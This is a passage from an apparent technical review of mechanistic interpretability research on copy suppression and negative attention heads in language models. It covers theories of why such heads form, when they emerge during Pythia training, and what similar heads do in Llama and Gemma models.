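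Some neurons in the last layer also compensate for an ablated head. Like copy suppression heads, they normally cancel part of what the head writes, and they cancel less when it is ablated. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for a tenth or more of one late head's direct effect. Different neurons did this for different prompts, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that these neurons may be related to suppression neurons.

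All of this could happen without the model having learned to repair itself. Rushing and Nanda discuss a more general explanation, in which each layer corrects whatever error remains in the prediction held in the residual stream. A later head can then move a name if earlier heads haven't already done so. In support of this, they found heads whose usual effect weakens when their own output is added to their input. They also cite evidence that the explanation doesn't apply universally, such as induction heads, which don't seem to be repaired.

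### Three theories of why such heads form

McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations for why training produces negative heads, and describe all of them as speculative.

The first theory is that the heads reduce overconfidence. Suppose a copied token is right 98% of the time and the model raises its probability from 0.98 to 0.99. This lowers the loss by 0.01 nats when the token is right, but raises it by 0.69 nats when the token is wrong, because the probability left for the other tokens has halved. On average the loss rises by about 0.004 nats, so a head that reversed the change would lower it. The calibration results fit this theory, but they would also fit a head that formed for another reason and happens to improve calibration.

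According to the second theory, negative heads correct naive copying. Most content words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early heads may learn to raise the logits of every content word that has appeared. This is reasonable on average, but it wrongly favors "love" after "All's fair in love and". A later head with access to more of the context can then lower the logits of the copied words.

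The third theory attributes negative heads to tied embedding and unembedding matrices, whose direct path favours repeating the current token. The strongest negative heads McDougall and colleagues found are in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's reproductions of it, which all tie these matrices. But the direct path favours only the current token, and L10H7 suppresses words from anywhere in the context. At "and", for example, the direct path favours another "and", not "love". MLP0 could also correct the bias long before layer 10.

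The exceptions for function words don't help decide between the theories, because function words rarely need protection from naive copying, and their short unembedding vectors reduce both the tied bias and the risk of overconfident predictions.

Pythia is a better test of whether copy suppression requires tying, because its embedding and unembedding matrices are untied. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression there too, but it was weaker, so tying isn't necessary for such heads to form. Tying might make them stronger, but the comparison can't show this because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in other ways, such as dropout and the order of attention and MLPs.

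### When suppression appears during training

The naive copying theory predicts that copying develops before suppression, or at least together with it. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked performance on the indirect-object task during the training of Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B. Early in training, all three models go through a phase in which they assign a higher probability to the wrong name, the one that occurs twice. The 160M model does worst at step 2,000, when it ranks the right name higher in only 32% of prompts. Its loss on ordinary text keeps falling throughout.

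A group of heads copies the repeated name to the output. Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' output with its average on prompts without a repeated name, and all three models moved towards the right name. When Dahiya and Blondin changed only the name that the heads read at the first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name, which confirms that the heads copy the name they read there.

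They then took the head that does most to lower the repeated name in the fully trained 160M model, L8H9, and traced it back:

| Training step | Attention to the repeated name | Direct effect on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.22 |

The head does almost nothing while copying is most harmful, and becomes active as the model recovers. When Dahiya and Blondin put the trained head's weights into the step-2,000 checkpoint, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, about a third of the way to its final value of 3.79. In two of Stanford's tied GPT-2 models, information about the repetition is also harmful before the suppressing heads develop.

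The order fits the naive copying theory. It also appears in both tied and untied models, which is further evidence against tying as the main cause. It fits the overconfidence theory less well, because at step 2,000 the 160M model gives the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4%, so the head has no extreme confidence to reduce in these prompts. The head could still have formed in response to other text, such as long repeated passages, where models become much more confident.

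It is less clear whether L8H9 is a copy suppression head in the strict sense. It lowers the logit of the repeated name, whereas L10H7 in GPT-2 Small lowers the logit of the correct one. Both heads could be suppressing whichever name earlier layers predict, but L8H9 might instead be responding to the repetition. Removing the prediction while keeping the repetition would distinguish these explanations. Dahiya and Blondin also point out that the order in which copying and suppression develop doesn't alone show that copying causes suppression to develop, since the training data might favour this order for other reasons.

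Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two one-billion-parameter models using Pythia's configuration, one normally and the other with less incentive to copy. For the second model, they left a token out of the loss if it and the token before it had already appeared as a pair in the context. For example, if "Barack Obama" had appeared earlier, predicting "Obama" after a later "Barack" didn't count towards the loss. This rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

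Of the ten heads in each model that attend most strongly to the token after an earlier copy of the current one, as induction heads do, two lower that token's logit in the normal model and six do in the model trained with repeated pairs left out of the loss. Leaving out these pairs removes the reward for copying them. It also means that the token induction would predict is always wrong among the tokens that still count, so lowering its logit always helps. Raising the logits of words from the context in general is still useful, because single words that recur in a new place still count. The naive copying theory would predict that a head then lowers the logit of the one word that can't be right.

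The altered model has fewer strong copying heads than the normal one, so suppression doesn't seem to depend on there being strong induction heads to counteract. However, the count covers only ten heads from the main run of each model, and it doesn't show whether these heads attend to a token because earlier layers predict it.

### Larger and newer models

McDougall and colleagues found no head as clear as L10H7 in the larger models they examined. According to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, projecting outputs onto unembedding vectors worked less well for other heads, so suppressors in larger models seem to use additional directions. In Llama models, the team kept finding heads whose W_OV has mostly negative eigenvalues. If v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −2, a head that reads v writes −2v, so it removes part of what it reads. In an untied model this may not lower the token's logit, so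 these eigenvalues are only indirect evidence of copy suppression.

Heads that suppress copying can appear to prefer facts. When a prompt contains a false statement such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", some heads favour the answer the model learned in training. But strengthening these heads can also suppress correct facts, so Campregher et al., in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, conclude that they suppress copying in general rather than recognise false statements. In larger models, the heads' behaviour depends more on the statement's subject matter. A rule that only lowers predicted tokens already in the context would not by itself produce such differences.

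*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies five heads in Gemma 3 12B that help to suppress the original answer when a question is negated. Replacing their outputs with those from the question without negation shifted the model back towards that answer by 21.4% on a normalised scale, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads. In the 4B model, five heads chosen in the same way produced a shift of 29.5%, but random heads produced 12.0%.

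Head L31H13 in the 12B model resembles L10H7 more closely, because part of its effect comes from attending to the answer in the prompt. Restoring only that part made the original answer about 14% more likely and the alternative slightly less likely. But a head could do this because it detects the negation, whether or not earlier layers predict the original answer. Showing that L31H13 suppresses copying as L10H7 does would require removing the earlier prediction, leaving the negation in place, and checking whether the head still attends to the answer.
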